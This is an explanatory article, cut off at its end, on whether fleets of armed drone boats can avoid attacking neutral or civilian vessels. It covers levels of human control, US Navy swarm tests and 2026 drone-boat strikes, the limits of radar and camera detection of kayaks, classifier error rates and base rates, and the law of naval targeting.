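# Can a fleet of armed drone boats be trusted not to attack neutral vessels?

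## What are armed drone-boat fleets, and what can they do today?

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV), or drone boat, is a boat with nobody aboard. A person steers it remotely, software steers it, or the two share the job. The Corsair, a drone boat that US forces used in combat in July 2026, is 24 feet long, carries up to 1,000 pounds of sensors or explosives, does about 35 knots and has a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles (The Aviationist, 2026). Some armed drone boats carry guns or missiles. Others, which militaries call one-way attack drones, carry a warhead and destroy themselves against the target.

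A *fleet*, which some writers call a "swarm", is several such boats that share information and coordinate their movements. The boats appeal to navies because they are cheap compared with a warship and no sailor dies when one sinks. Ukraine, whose navy Russia had largely destroyed, used explosive drone boats to help push Russia's Black Sea Fleet to operate more cautiously, according to Anadolu's *EXPLAINER*.

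As early as 1944–5, the US military developed an uncrewed, radio-controlled bomb boat with a 4,000-pound charge, which sank a decommissioned freighter in two minutes in a test, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). An operator directs a radio-controlled boat, whereas newer software, running on several boats at once, can find, follow and classify a vessel and, in principle, attack it.

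That software could label a vessel incorrectly. A *neutral vessel* belongs to a state outside the conflict. A *civilian vessel* is a vessel of any nationality that is not a military objective. A kayak from an enemy town is civilian but not neutral, and the fleet must not attack it either.

### From a radar echo to an attack

Whatever the weapon, an attack runs through five stages.

1. *Detection.* A radar, camera or other sensor picks up something that isn't open water. That something is now a *contact*.
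2. *Tracking.* Software, or a person at a screen, links one echo to the next, so that the contact has a position, a speed and a heading.
3. *Classification.* The contact gets a category: kayak, fishing boat, attack craft.
4. *Decision.* A person or a program settles whether to use force. The category alone can't settle it, since a fishing boat can carry a bomb and a warship can belong to a neutral state.
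5. *Attack*, or *engagement*. The boat closes in and fires, or rams.

People can keep more or less of this for themselves. Four arrangements cover most of the ground:

| Stage | Remote control | Human approval | Human supervision | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Operator watches the radar and camera pictures and spots the contact | Software flags the contact to an operator | Software flags the contact; the supervisor may be looking at another boat | Software flags the contact; nobody need be watching |
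| Tracking | Operator steers to keep the contact in view | Software follows it; operator can drop the track | Software follows it and sends status updates | Software follows it |
| Classification | Operator judges what it is | Software proposes a category; operator checks it | Software assigns a category; supervisor can correct it | Software's category stands |
| Decision | Operator decides | Software recommends; nothing happens until a person says yes | Software goes ahead unless a person says no | Software goes ahead |
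| Attack | Operator steers, aims and fires | Software may steer and aim once it has the yes | Software attacks; supervisor can abort while the link holds | Software attacks on its own |

The decision row matters most. If the human doesn't answer, the attack doesn't happen under human approval but goes ahead under human supervision. Specialists often describe the human as "in the loop" under approval, "on the loop" under supervision and "out of the loop" under full autonomy.

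To stop a mistaken attack, a human supervisor needs enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. Both requirements appear in CCW (2019), a working paper from talks between states on autonomous weapons, held under a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A boat at 35 knots covers about 18 metres a second, so if its software commits to a ramming attack from 500 metres away, the supervisor has less than half a minute to see the mistake and stop the boat.

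A real boat can fit more than one column, because it can navigate with full autonomy and still need a person's approval to fire. This is one reason why *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that autonomy is not binary. The paper also distinguishes autonomy, which is a system's latitude in how it pursues its goals, from intelligence, which is its ability to work out the best course of action. A boat with a better classifier therefore gains the authority to fire only if people grant it.

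Mixing also makes the term *autonomous weapon* ambiguous. It usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, which is close to the definition in the US military's directive on the subject. This covers the last two columns of the table, since an attack can happen without a supervisor doing anything. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, defines the term by what the system is *able* to do without intervention, whether or not a human is in the loop at the time. By that definition, a boat that waits for approval is still an autonomous weapon if its software could attack without it. The difference matters because a navy can honestly tell the public that a human approves every shot while it buys boats that need only a change of settings to attack without approval.

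In 2021, Spazian and colleagues thought that systems performing every step of a mission autonomously were in all likelihood not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. They were more open to limited autonomy in specific tasks under specific conditions. Five years later, the technical judgement deserves the least weight of the three.

### Five boats and a kayak

Picture five armed boats that guard a ship off a busy coast. They patrol a line between the ship and the shore, each with its own radar and camera, and pass their contacts to one another by radio. Ferries, yachts and fishing boats go by all day. Of every thousand contacts, one is hostile. (That share is the *base rate*. One in a thousand is a round number for illustration, not a measurement from any real coast.)

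Then someone in a kayak paddles across the patrol line.

The nearest boat's radar picks up a faint echo. After several sweeps, the software has a track of a small, slow object heading for the ship. The camera shows a low shape with something moving on top of it, and the classifier must assign that shape to a category. If it chooses "kayak", the boat may shadow the paddler for a while and then return to its line. If it chooses "attack craft", the other four boats receive that label along with the track.

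Whether the boat attacks the paddler now depends on how people are involved. Under remote control, an operator has been watching the picture all along and may well see the paddle. Under approval, the boat attacks only if an operator mistakenly approves its request. Under supervision, someone watching five boats has to notice the mistake unprompted and stop the attack in time. Under full autonomy, only whatever further checks the designers built in can prevent the attack.

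The wrong label is a *false positive*, meaning that the system reports a harmless contact as hostile. An attack on the kayak would be a *wrongful engagement*, the use of force against a vessel that was not a lawful target. False positives harm nobody if a person or another check catches every one before an attack.

### Two meanings of "predictable"

Before the five boats go out, their commander will want to know what they will do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN institute UNIDIR, begins with the demand that AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. But when UNIDIR announced a discussion of the subject, it asked about both technical and operational predictability, and a boat can be predictable in one sense but not the other.

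- *Technical predictability:* does the system do the same thing again under the same conditions?
- *Operational predictability:* can its users foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in an environment that keeps changing?

Suppose the boats report as hostile any small craft that comes within 500 metres of the ship at more than 20 knots. This rule is predictable in a technical sense, because the same recorded track always produces the same answer. But if a storm sends a dozen fishing boats racing past the ship to harbour, the commander will receive a dozen hostile reports that nobody foresaw, even though the rule worked exactly as designed.

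Unpredictable behavior can also have predictable effects. Boats may vary their patrol routes at random, but if only the route is random, the commander can foresee the effects well enough. Blanchard and colleagues make the related argument that even a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible.

So a boat has no fixed predictability score. Spazian and colleagues describe predictability as neither static nor universally measurable, because it depends, among other things, on how well users understand the system and where they use it. If the five boats move from an empty test range to a fishing ground, their operational predictability drops, even if their code stays the same. Blanchard and colleagues expect every real weapon to fall somewhere between fully predictable and fully unpredictable, and note that hardware and software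 limit what any system can do. For example, a boat without a gun can't shoot a kayak, though it can still run one down.

The operational sense is the one that matters for the paddler. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. In a passage that Blanchard and colleagues quote, it aimed the ban at weapons whose *effects* people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, so the ban could cover even a boat that repeated its behavior perfectly.

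### From the James River to Replicator

The US Navy first demonstrated its cooperating boats on the James River in Virginia, over two weeks in August 2014. As many as 13 took part, under autonomous or remote control, according to the Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014). They used CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing), a kit of sensors and software that fits almost any boat. The boats escorted a valuable ship until a simulated enemy appeared, then sped off and surrounded it. Navy leaders had in mind the October 2000 attack on the destroyer USS *Cole* off Yemen, in which a small boat full of explosives killed 17 sailors.

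The boats chose their own routes and coordinated their movements. But Defense One's *The US Navy’s Autonomous Swarm Boats Can Now Decide What to Attack* later reported that a human had to tell them which vessel to swarm, and the Office of Naval Research said that a supervising sailor would have to initiate any weapons fire. The coordination was also crude, since one threatening vessel might attract the whole swarm and leave the way open for another.

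Two years later, in the lower Chesapeake Bay, the boats took over part of the job of telling harmless vessels from suspicious ones. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) describes them patrolling a large area of open water. When an unknown vessel entered, the group decided which boat should approach and classify it. That boat communicated with others so that they could help track and trail the vessel, while the rest kept patrolling. A human supervisor received status updates.

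The classifier worked from images. Robert Brizzolara, who managed the program, told Defense One that his team had looked at many approaches to automated target recognition, that adapting them to the sea "was not straightforward", and that the one they ended up with "works very well". Neither the Navy's release nor Defense One's article includes an error rate or a count of the harmless vessels the boats inspected. The article's headline also overstates the test. The boats labelled a vessel and followed it, but the Navy did not report that they fired on it. The system could also weigh a vessel's behaviour, such as how close it was getting to a port, but the Navy did not demonstrate this.

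By early 2024 the Pentagon was asking industry for boats like these in large numbers. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, issued a request called PRIME (Production-Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary), described in detail in The War Zone's *Drone Boat Swarm Vision Laid Out By DoD*. The unit wanted interceptors that could travel 500 to 1,000 nautical miles, loiter for days, then sprint at 35 knots or more "to interdict a noncooperative, maneuvering vessel". The boats would have to work in groups, keep operating after losing some boats, and cope with a target that hid among civilian vessels, all in crowded shipping lanes, without GPS, and with the link to their human overseers down. Makers would have to show that they could quickly reach a rate of at least ten boats a month.

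The ability to tell vessels apart by hull shape, masts or painted letters was near the bottom of the list, as a "tertiary" attribute that was desirable but not required. The ability to carry "effectors", the usual US military word for weapons and electronic-warfare equipment, was also tertiary. A boat in a crowded lane needs good recognition to keep following the right vessel, even if a person has already picked out that vessel by other means and the boat has only to catch it. That is a charitable reading of the list, and it fits the requirement that the boats intercept "if instructed to do so". If a boat loses its target behind a trawler and picks up the trawler's track instead, it has in effect made the trawler its target, and without good recognition it has little chance of detecting the error.

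PRIME appeared alongside Replicator, a broader Pentagon push to get thousands of new uncrewed systems into service within about two years. Replicator was meant to speed up other programs and was not itself a program, nor did it have direct funding. As a caution about that goal, The War Zone cited Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then the head of US naval forces in the Middle East, on an earlier drone-boat project. It had drawn more than 100 proposals, the organisers took 15 of them to the region for a demonstration, and roughly half of those were not good enough. There were accidents in trials in 2025, but that December the Navy still gave Saronic, a three-year-old Texas company, a $392 million production contract for the Corsair, as Anadolu reported.

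### What armed boats did in 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that drone speedboats were patrolling as part of its operations against Iran, the first time Washington had acknowledged using such boats in a conflict, according to Marine Link's *US drone boats are unmanned and deployed in conflict with Iran* (2026). In June a Corsair drone boat picked up two Army aviators whose helicopter had crashed off Oman. Task Force 59, the US Fifth Fleet's unit for uncrewed systems, operated the boat, according to Military Times. Up to that point, the boats' publicly known work had been surveillance and rescue.

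On July 12, three Corsair drone boats loaded with explosives hit the port at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, announced the attack as the first American use of sea drones in combat (*U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran*, 2026). A 25-second video shows the boats closing on a pier where a midget submarine sits on a maintenance gantry, but it ends at the explosions and doesn't show the damage. CENTCOM chose to attack in daylight, which The Maritime Executive took as a sign that earlier airstrikes had left little to stop a boat there (*U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard*, 2026).

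Human planners very probably chose the target, a pier, because it is a fixed installation inside a well-known base, but this is an inference that nobody has publicly confirmed. CENTCOM named the facility and claimed the strike for its forces, but did not say in its statement who or what selected the pier, or whether people or software steered the boats to it. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) describes the boats approaching "under autonomous control", a phrase absent from CENTCOM's statement. New Atlas also credits the strike to Task Force 59, whereas a defence official told USNI News that CENTCOM had run it directly, as The Aviationist relayed. A Corsair can operate autonomously or under remote supervision, as gCaptain (2026) notes, so the boat's design doesn't settle how it was controlled in this strike.

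A few days later, at July's Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) naval exercise, a Navy drone-boat unit sent a small boat with an explosive warhead into the side of the USS *Peleliu*, a decommissioned amphibious assault ship. It left a substantial hole at the waterline while a second drone boat filmed. The Maritime Executive describes the unit "driving" the boat into the hull, which suggests but doesn't establish that a person was controlling it. The *Peleliu* was the exercise's designated target for sinking. The same article calls this the Navy's first modern live-fire drone-boat exercise, although The War Zone had mentioned a 2023 test in which the Navy hit a moving, towed target with an uncrewed craft carrying a warhead.

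In September, Ukraine's navy announced that one of its drone boats, a Sargan-3000 with a 12.7 mm machine gun, had destroyed a Russian drone boat in the Black Sea in what it called the first battle of its kind. More is publicly known about human control in this case than in either American case. Ukrainian military intelligence located the Russian boat and naval crews steered theirs toward it, according to TechRadar's *First-ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle* (2026) describes a remotely controlled gun and an operator firing short bursts at the hull, mast and antennas. So people found the target, approached it and shot it, although TechRadar's headline calls the drones "autonomous" and UNN's *For the first time in history*, which passed on the navy's announcement, refers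 to an "automatic turret".

TechRadar found no independent confirmation of Ukraine's claim to have won the first battle between drone boats. It also reported that no video had appeared, but that is out of date or mistaken. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine triumphs in 'first-ever' drone-vs-drone boat battle* (2026) describes Ukrainian navy footage of the Russian boat sinking. Because the footage comes from Ukraine, it does not independently confirm the claim.

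Larger drone boats are coming. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported a medium-sized uncrewed vessel's first deployment in late October.

None of the three attacks required anything like the judgement that the kayak calls for. Bandar Abbas was the boldest, but it is the least informative on this point because the target was a pier, which doesn't move. Planners can study a pier for weeks, check it against satellite pictures and give the boat its coordinates. After that, accurate navigation matters far more than recognising the target. Off the busy coast, the contacts move, nobody has vetted them beforehand, and 999 in every 1,000 should be left alone. Navies may have tested armed boats on that problem in secret. Among these events, the closest public example is the 2016 Chesapeake Bay test, where the boats classified an unknown vessel as "harmless"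 or "suspicious" and then, at most, followed it.

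## Why is a kayak hard for a machine to recognise?

Before the software on the five boats can treat the kayak as harmless, it has to find it, follow it and put it in the right category. Four different errors can occur along the way:

- *Missed detection.* Nothing picks the kayak out from the water, so the boat may run the paddler down.
- *Lost or swapped track.* The software drops the kayak and later starts a new track without its history, or it confuses the kayak's track with that of a vessel passing close by.
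- *Wrong class.* "Kayak" is on the software's list of categories, but it picks another one.
- *Unfamiliar object.* "Kayak" isn't on the list, so the software picks whichever category fits best.

The remedies differ. A better radar helps with missed detections but does nothing for a classifier that has no category for kayaks.

### Radar and AIS

A marine radar sends out pulses of radio waves and displays the echoes. A kayak's plastic, wood or fibreglass hull reflects these pulses more weakly than a metal hull does. Waves on the water also reflect them, producing unwanted echoes that sailors call *sea clutter*. If an operator or a program filters out faint echoes to remove this clutter, the filter may also remove the kayak's echo.

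Springuel, MacDonald and Travis (2005), in *Radar, Reflectors and Sea Kayaks*, tested how well radar detects kayaks off the coast of Maine. Paddlers followed fixed routes, with and without radar reflectors, while people on a radar-equipped vessel rated the signal on each sweep as absent, weak to moderate, or strong. Kayaks showed up consistently at an eighth and a quarter of a nautical mile (about 230 and 460 metres), and the signal weakened with distance. At one mile they were rarely visible, with or without a reflector, according to the University of Maine's *Sea Kayak Visibility Studied*.

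A small drone boat is a poor platform for detecting kayaks by radar. Springuel and colleagues found that a radar's own motion can make it worse at picking up targets, and that rough water affects detection more when the antenna is low. Their trials date from 2003 and 2004, and radars have improved since, but small plastic hulls are still hard to detect. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) describes a test in Norway's Trondheim Fjord that used a 4.7-metre boat, chosen because its low, non-metallic hull reflects so little of the radar signal. The test radar stood about 15 metres above the sea, higher than a 24-foot drone boat is likely to carry one.

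At 35 knots, a drone boat that first detects a kayak a quarter of a nautical mile away could reach the paddler in about 26 seconds.

The echo can also come and go in waves. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says in *Collision between US Coast Guard Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata* that radar often has difficulty detecting small wooden and fibreglass vessels, particularly when they disappear into the trough of each swell. The cutter hit the Desakata, a small fibreglass fishing boat, at 29 knots in six-foot seas, killing one of the two people on the boat. The cutter had no recorder, so nobody knows whether the boat appeared on its radar. The NTSB also found that neither crew was keeping a proper lookout.

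An intermittent echo produces a broken track. Suppose the software has followed the kayak from the beach for half an hour. If the echo vanishes for several sweeps, the software may drop the track and then report a "new" object close to the ship. It is worse if the software swaps the identities of two vessels. If a speedboat passes the kayak while both echoes are weak, the software can attach the speedboat's history to the kayak. *USVTrack* (2025), a set of radar and camera recordings made from a drone boat on inland waterways, warns that swapped identities and small targets remain critical problems.

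Sensors also leave gaps in coverage. The drone boat in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026) had a radar that covered 50 to 1,612 metres but was blind across 65 degrees behind the boat, nearly a fifth of a circle, and vessels intermittently disappeared into that sector. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, was reliable only out to 50 metres. Five boats can cover one another's blind sectors if they correctly match up their tracks.

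Close to shore, the software may discard a kayak's echo along with the land's. Tracking programs usually ignore echoes from land by masking out the coastline, and an imprecise mask also covers the water beside it. Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues (2025) describe kayaks as a particular challenge in *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* because they are small and stay close to the dock. The team tracked nearby vessels better with a precise laser map of the dock, but had to filter out objects that might move so that a moored boat wasn't mapped as land.

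The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a vessel's name, type and position by radio, which would help a great deal in identifying a ferry. Crews enter the name and type by hand, however, and *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) rates those entries as unreliable in practice. International rules require AIS only on larger vessels and passenger ships, and a kayak normally transmits nothing. Many other harmless small boats don't transmit either, and an attacker presumably wouldn't, so the lack of a signal is almost useless for distinguishing a kayak from a threat.

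### Cameras

Radar can measure a kayak's position and speed, but it can't show what type of vessel it is. The drone boat needs a camera to do that, and the kayak must cover enough pixels in the image to be recognised.

In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree view, a five-metre kayak 500 metres away is about 17 pixels long from the side, and the paddler rises about three pixels above the water. From the front, the hull is about two pixels wide. A zoom lens gives more pixels but covers a narrower slice of sea, so something else, usually the radar, has to direct the camera, and a kayak returns only a weak radar echo.

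The sea also interferes with the few pixels there are. A wave can hide the hull, and spray can cover the lens. In infrared images, ripples, clouds and wakes easily cause false and missed detections, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026). People have similar trouble. The NTSB thought that the fishing boat's white canopy, nine feet above the water, could have been mistaken for a whitecap. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes another case, in which a boat serving a wind farm hit and sank a low-lying drone boat that its crew hadn't seen. The wind farm boat was reportedly heading into the sun's reflection.

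### The Lake Erie collision

In the best-documented case of a low craft going unseen, a 45-foot motorboat ran over a research drone boat on Lake Erie on August 10, 2024. The NTSB published its findings in October 2026. The drone, a SeaTrac SP-48, belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). It was 15.7 feet long, close to the size of a sea kayak, and only about a foot of its hull was above the water, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026).

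The NTSB concluded that a motorboat operator with six decades of boating experience had only a limited chance of spotting a drone boat, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. He was travelling at about 20 knots in three-foot waves, an hour before sunset. His radar was off, as the rules allowed, and would probably have shown little anyway because the drone was made of fibreglass.

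Accounts differ on whether AIS would have revealed the drone's position. The Maritime Executive writes that it would have, but Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that the radar and AIS sets typical of pleasure boats in the area were unlikely to detect the drone. Both could be right if the drone was transmitting and few local boats had a working receiver, but that is a guess.

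The drone didn't detect the motorboat either. Its navigational cameras were off, and its pilot was passively monitoring it from home. It was in a mode that automatically brought it back whenever it drifted more than 150 feet, but it couldn't assess traffic or sound a warning.

This is good evidence about low fibreglass craft but weak evidence about recognition software, since it doesn't involve software failing to recognise the drone. A kayak is also somewhat easier to see, because the paddler's body rises above the hull and the paddle moves. Still, one of the NTSB's six recommendations is useful here, that NOAA test whether the vessels typical of an area can detect each of its drones. A navy could run the reverse test, checking whether its armed boats can detect the small craft typical of a coast.

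### How well does software detect small craft?

Much of the public evidence comes from civilian contests. In one series, teams submit software and the organisers score it on images whose correct labels they keep hidden. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round, and *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) covers the one before.

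In the obstacle-detection contests for drone boats, *recall* is the share of real obstacles, such as boats, buoys and swimmers, that the software finds. *Precision* is the share of the obstacles it reports that are real.

| Contest | Software | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, no small-computer limit | WaterFormer (winner) | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| 2025, no small-computer limit | WSFormer (second) | 82.9% | 79.8% |
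| 2026, small onboard computer | DSOS-Net (winner) | 62.6% | 69.7% |
| 2026, small onboard computer | newlight (fifth) | 32.1% | 75.8% |

The 2026 entries had to process at least 30 images a second on the kind of low-power device a small boat might carry. Under these limits, the winner missed three in ten obstacles, and more than a third of the obstacles it reported were just water. It also scored slightly below the previous year's winner.

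Small objects cause much of the difficulty. In a related 2026 contest, the software also had to outline each obstacle and name its type. In Kiefer and colleagues' plot of the results by size, the detection rate is lowest for the smallest obstacles, which are also the most numerous. PanSR, the strongest system in the comparison, scored 95 out of 100 on water, sky and fixed obstacles but only 43 on obstacles that can move.

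Software does even worse in the dark. Another contest supplied ordinary images, thermal images and lidar data, and measured how well the software's outline of each moving obstacle overlapped with the true one. The winner's overlap fell from 79% by day to 35% at night, and the second-placed entry's fell from 70% to 7%. A thermal camera doesn't help much if the software can't combine its images with the other sensor data.

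Thermal images alone gave more encouraging results. The best entry scored 0.83 out of 1 for finding vessels and navigational objects when a rough box around the object was enough, and 0.49 when the organisers also rewarded tight boxes. A rough box would be enough for the kayak. But 63% of the objects in the images were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and small objects were again the main difficulty. The winning software also took two to three minutes per image on a powerful data-centre chip, and a boat at 35 knots travels more than a nautical mile in two minutes. The third-placed entry was nearly as accurate and processed about 1.5 images a second, so a usable version isn't far off.

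These scores don't predict how well the five boats would perform, because the contests score single images, whereas a boat films continuously and gets many chances to detect a paddler. A navy can also buy better cameras and collect far more training images than the 704 in the thermal contest. However, most of these contests test only whether a system can tell that something is there or roughly what it is, and none tests whether it can tell if that thing is hostile.

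Military error rates would be more useful, but neither the US Navy's announcement of its 2016 classification test nor Defense One gave any. Other navies or manufacturers may have published figures.

### Objects the software has never seen

The contest that required obstacles to be classified by type had eight categories of movable obstacle: boat or ship, buoy, row boat, swimmer, animal, paddle board, float and "other". Kayak was not among them. *USVTrack* includes footage of kayaks but does not label them, because there were too few. Software trained on such data can become good at recognising boats in general without learning to recognise kayaks.

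An ordinary classifier has to put every object into one of the categories it was trained on, even if none of them fits, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains. Suppose the categories are ferry, fishing boat and attack craft, and the object is a kayak at dusk. The classifier computes a raw score for each category, say 0, 1 and 2.5. A standard formula called softmax then raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives 6% ferry, 17% fishing boat and 77% attack craft. The percentages must add up to 100 even when every category is wrong. So 77% means that "attack craft" fits better than the other two, not that 77% of such objects are attack craft.

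Software can answer "unknown" whenever its top score is low, but unfamiliar objects often don't get low scores. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on finding aircraft in radar images, cites earlier work by Dhamija, who found that most detectors were overconfident when they mistook unknown objects for known ones. Researchers have also tried measuring how far an object lies from the training examples, or how much the answer changes when they randomly switch off parts of the network. But nobody can collect a representative sample of unknown objects, because they include everything left out of the training data. A paddle board, a raft and a half-sunk fishing boat may all be unfamiliar in different ways.

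Even a correct "unknown" protects the paddler only if the fleet's rules treat unknown contacts as ones not to attack.

### Why most "hostile" reports can be wrong

This example assumes that the five boats have a classifier far better than any in the table above, one that flags 99% of hostile craft and only 1% of harmless craft. It also assumes that one contact in 1,000 is hostile.

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 contacts are hostile and the classifier flags 99 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless contacts, that adds 999 false alarms. Of the 1,098 contacts it flags as hostile, only 99, or about 9%, are hostile.

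The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of hostile craft flagged and *f* the share of harmless craft flagged, then the share of reports that are right is

$$\frac{b \times s}{b \times s + (1-b) \times f}$$

With the same classifier, the answer depends heavily on where the boats are:

| Hostile share of contacts | "Hostile" reports that are right |
|---|---|
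| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The classifier would therefore look trustworthy in a trial where one boat in ten plays the enemy, but off the busy coast, nine out of ten boats it flagged as hostile would be neutral.

The 1% is also an average, and the paddler may do much worse than average. Suppose nine in ten harmless contacts are larger vessels, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and the rest are small craft, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is still 1%, but a kayak is eleven times as likely as a ferry to be mislabelled. The risk also depends on whether the 1% applies to each contact or to each image. If a classifier has a 1% chance of error on each image and examines 50 images of the kayak, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent.

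Designers can make the classifier stricter by requiring a higher score before it reports a contact as hostile. The price is missed attackers. How many depends on how far the scores of hostile and harmless craft overlap. The next table assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the 99% and 1% above. The figures are per 100,000 contacts, 100 of them hostile:

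| Harmless craft flagged | False reports | Attackers missed | "Hostile" reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | fewer than 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 999 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 6 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 18 | 89% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 35 | 99% |

If the commander wants reports that are right about nine times in ten, 18 of every 100 attackers will get through. With the *Cole* in mind, a commander might well prefer the looser setting and accept more false alarms. Real software shows a similar trade-off. Kiefer and colleagues found that WSFormer gave the fewest false alarms on small obstacles in 2025 but detected fewer obstacles overall.

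Real scores are unlikely to form two tidy bell curves, partly because some objects will be unfamiliar to the classifier. If it wrongly gives kayaks high "attack craft" scores, a stricter threshold will exclude borderline trawlers but not the kayaks.

A second, independent check would help more. Suppose the fleet reports a contact as hostile only if two checks agree, and each check has the original 99% and 1% rates and errors unrelated to the other's. About 91% of reports are then right, and the fleet misses only two attackers in 100 instead of 18. Keeping the errors unrelated is hard. A second camera that runs the same classifier and points into the same glare may well make the same mistake, and a second boat that only passes on the first boat's report adds no evidence. A person who steers a boat closer and looks for a paddle comes nearer to providing an independent check.

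## Once a vessel is recognised, how can anyone tell whether it may be attacked?

Even when the classifier labels a vessel correctly, the commander may not know whether the fleet is allowed to attack it. Suppose three boats cross the patrol line and the software correctly labels each of them "fishing boat". The first crew is only fishing, the second is also radioing the guarded ship's position to the enemy's navy, and the third has a bomb under its nets.

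Two sets of rules, which are easily confused, determine whether a vessel may be attacked. The law of naval warfare applies in armed conflict and makes a vessel a target because of what it is or what it does for the enemy, so a navy at war may sink an enemy warship at anchor even if the warship threatens nobody. Self-defence also applies in peacetime and depends on whether the vessel is about to attack. A crew may fire on a speedboat on a bombing run to save their ship, even if the boat belongs to no enemy state.

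### Lawful targets

No single modern treaty covers the conduct of naval warfare, so navies rely heavily on custom and expert manuals. One influential manual is the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), which is in the legal database of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It binds no state, but it has shaped national military manuals, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*. Experts began updating the manual in 2019.

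The manual permits attacks only on *military objectives*. To qualify, an object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. Enemy warships normally qualify, but most other vessels start out protected:

| Vessel | Starting position | What can change it |
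|---|---|---|
| Enemy warship | Lawful target | Surrender |
| Enemy merchant vessel | Protected | Carrying troops or military materials, laying mines, scouting, sailing in convoy with enemy warships, carrying arms that could damage a warship, refusing an order to stop |
| Neutral merchant vessel | Protected | Similar help to the enemy; or, on reasonable suspicion of carrying contraband or breaching a blockade, "intentionally and clearly" refusing to stop after a warning |
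| Enemy's small coastal fishing boat | Specially protected | Breaking the conditions of its protection, and even then only as a last resort |

The kayak is a merchant vessel, because the manual's definition covers any vessel in "commercial or private service" that isn't a state vessel. If the paddler comes from an enemy town, the fleet may attack the kayak only if it has become a military objective, for example by refusing an order to stop. A paddler who never hears the order hasn't refused it, but in both cases the drone boat would log the same thing, that it sent an order and the kayak kept moving.

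Fishing boats keep their protection while they go about their normal work, submit to inspection, don't intentionally get in the way of combatants, and obey orders to stop or move. A navy may attack a boat that breaks one of these conditions only if it can't divert, capture or otherwise control the boat. The breach must also be grave enough that the boat has become, or can reasonably be assumed to be, a military objective, and the expected harm to civilians must not be disproportionate. So the normal response to the crew radioing the ship's position is to order the boat to stop, board it and take the radio.

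A drone boat can't board a vessel, but that doesn't seem to make capture "not feasible" whenever drone boats are on guard, at least in the running example, where the ship behind the patrol line presumably has sailors who could board a fishing boat. A careless commander might decide otherwise and treat attack as the first option, when it is meant to be the last resort.

Neutral merchant ships are even harder to judge, because the evidence that they have lost their protection is often below deck or in the ship's papers. A neutral flag is only initial evidence that a ship is neutral, and a warship's commander who doubts it may stop and search the ship. ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026) describes ownership, crews and cargo as often disconnected from any single flag state. At the start of 2025 the world's merchant fleet had about 112,500 vessels of at least 100 gross tons, registered in more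 than 150 countries. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) doubt that autonomous weapons are suited to judging whether a merchant ship carries enemy troops, and say such weapons probably couldn't search or capture the ship to find out.

A vessel correctly identified as a lawful target can also stop being one. This happens when an enemy warship surrenders, and Sparrow and Lucas argue that, morally at least, the same is true when a warship is too badly damaged to fight or even to signal. They point out that the duty to notice such changes depends on whether a drone boat is more like a weapon or a vessel. If a ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, its destruction is tragic but not criminal, because a torpedo is a weapon and isn't expected to be able to detect surrender, whereas it is a war crime for a crewed vessel to fire on a ship that has surrendered.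 A drone boat that patrols for days before attacking seems more like a vessel, and if it should be treated as one, it needs some way to recognise surrender.

### Doubt, disguise and a second manual

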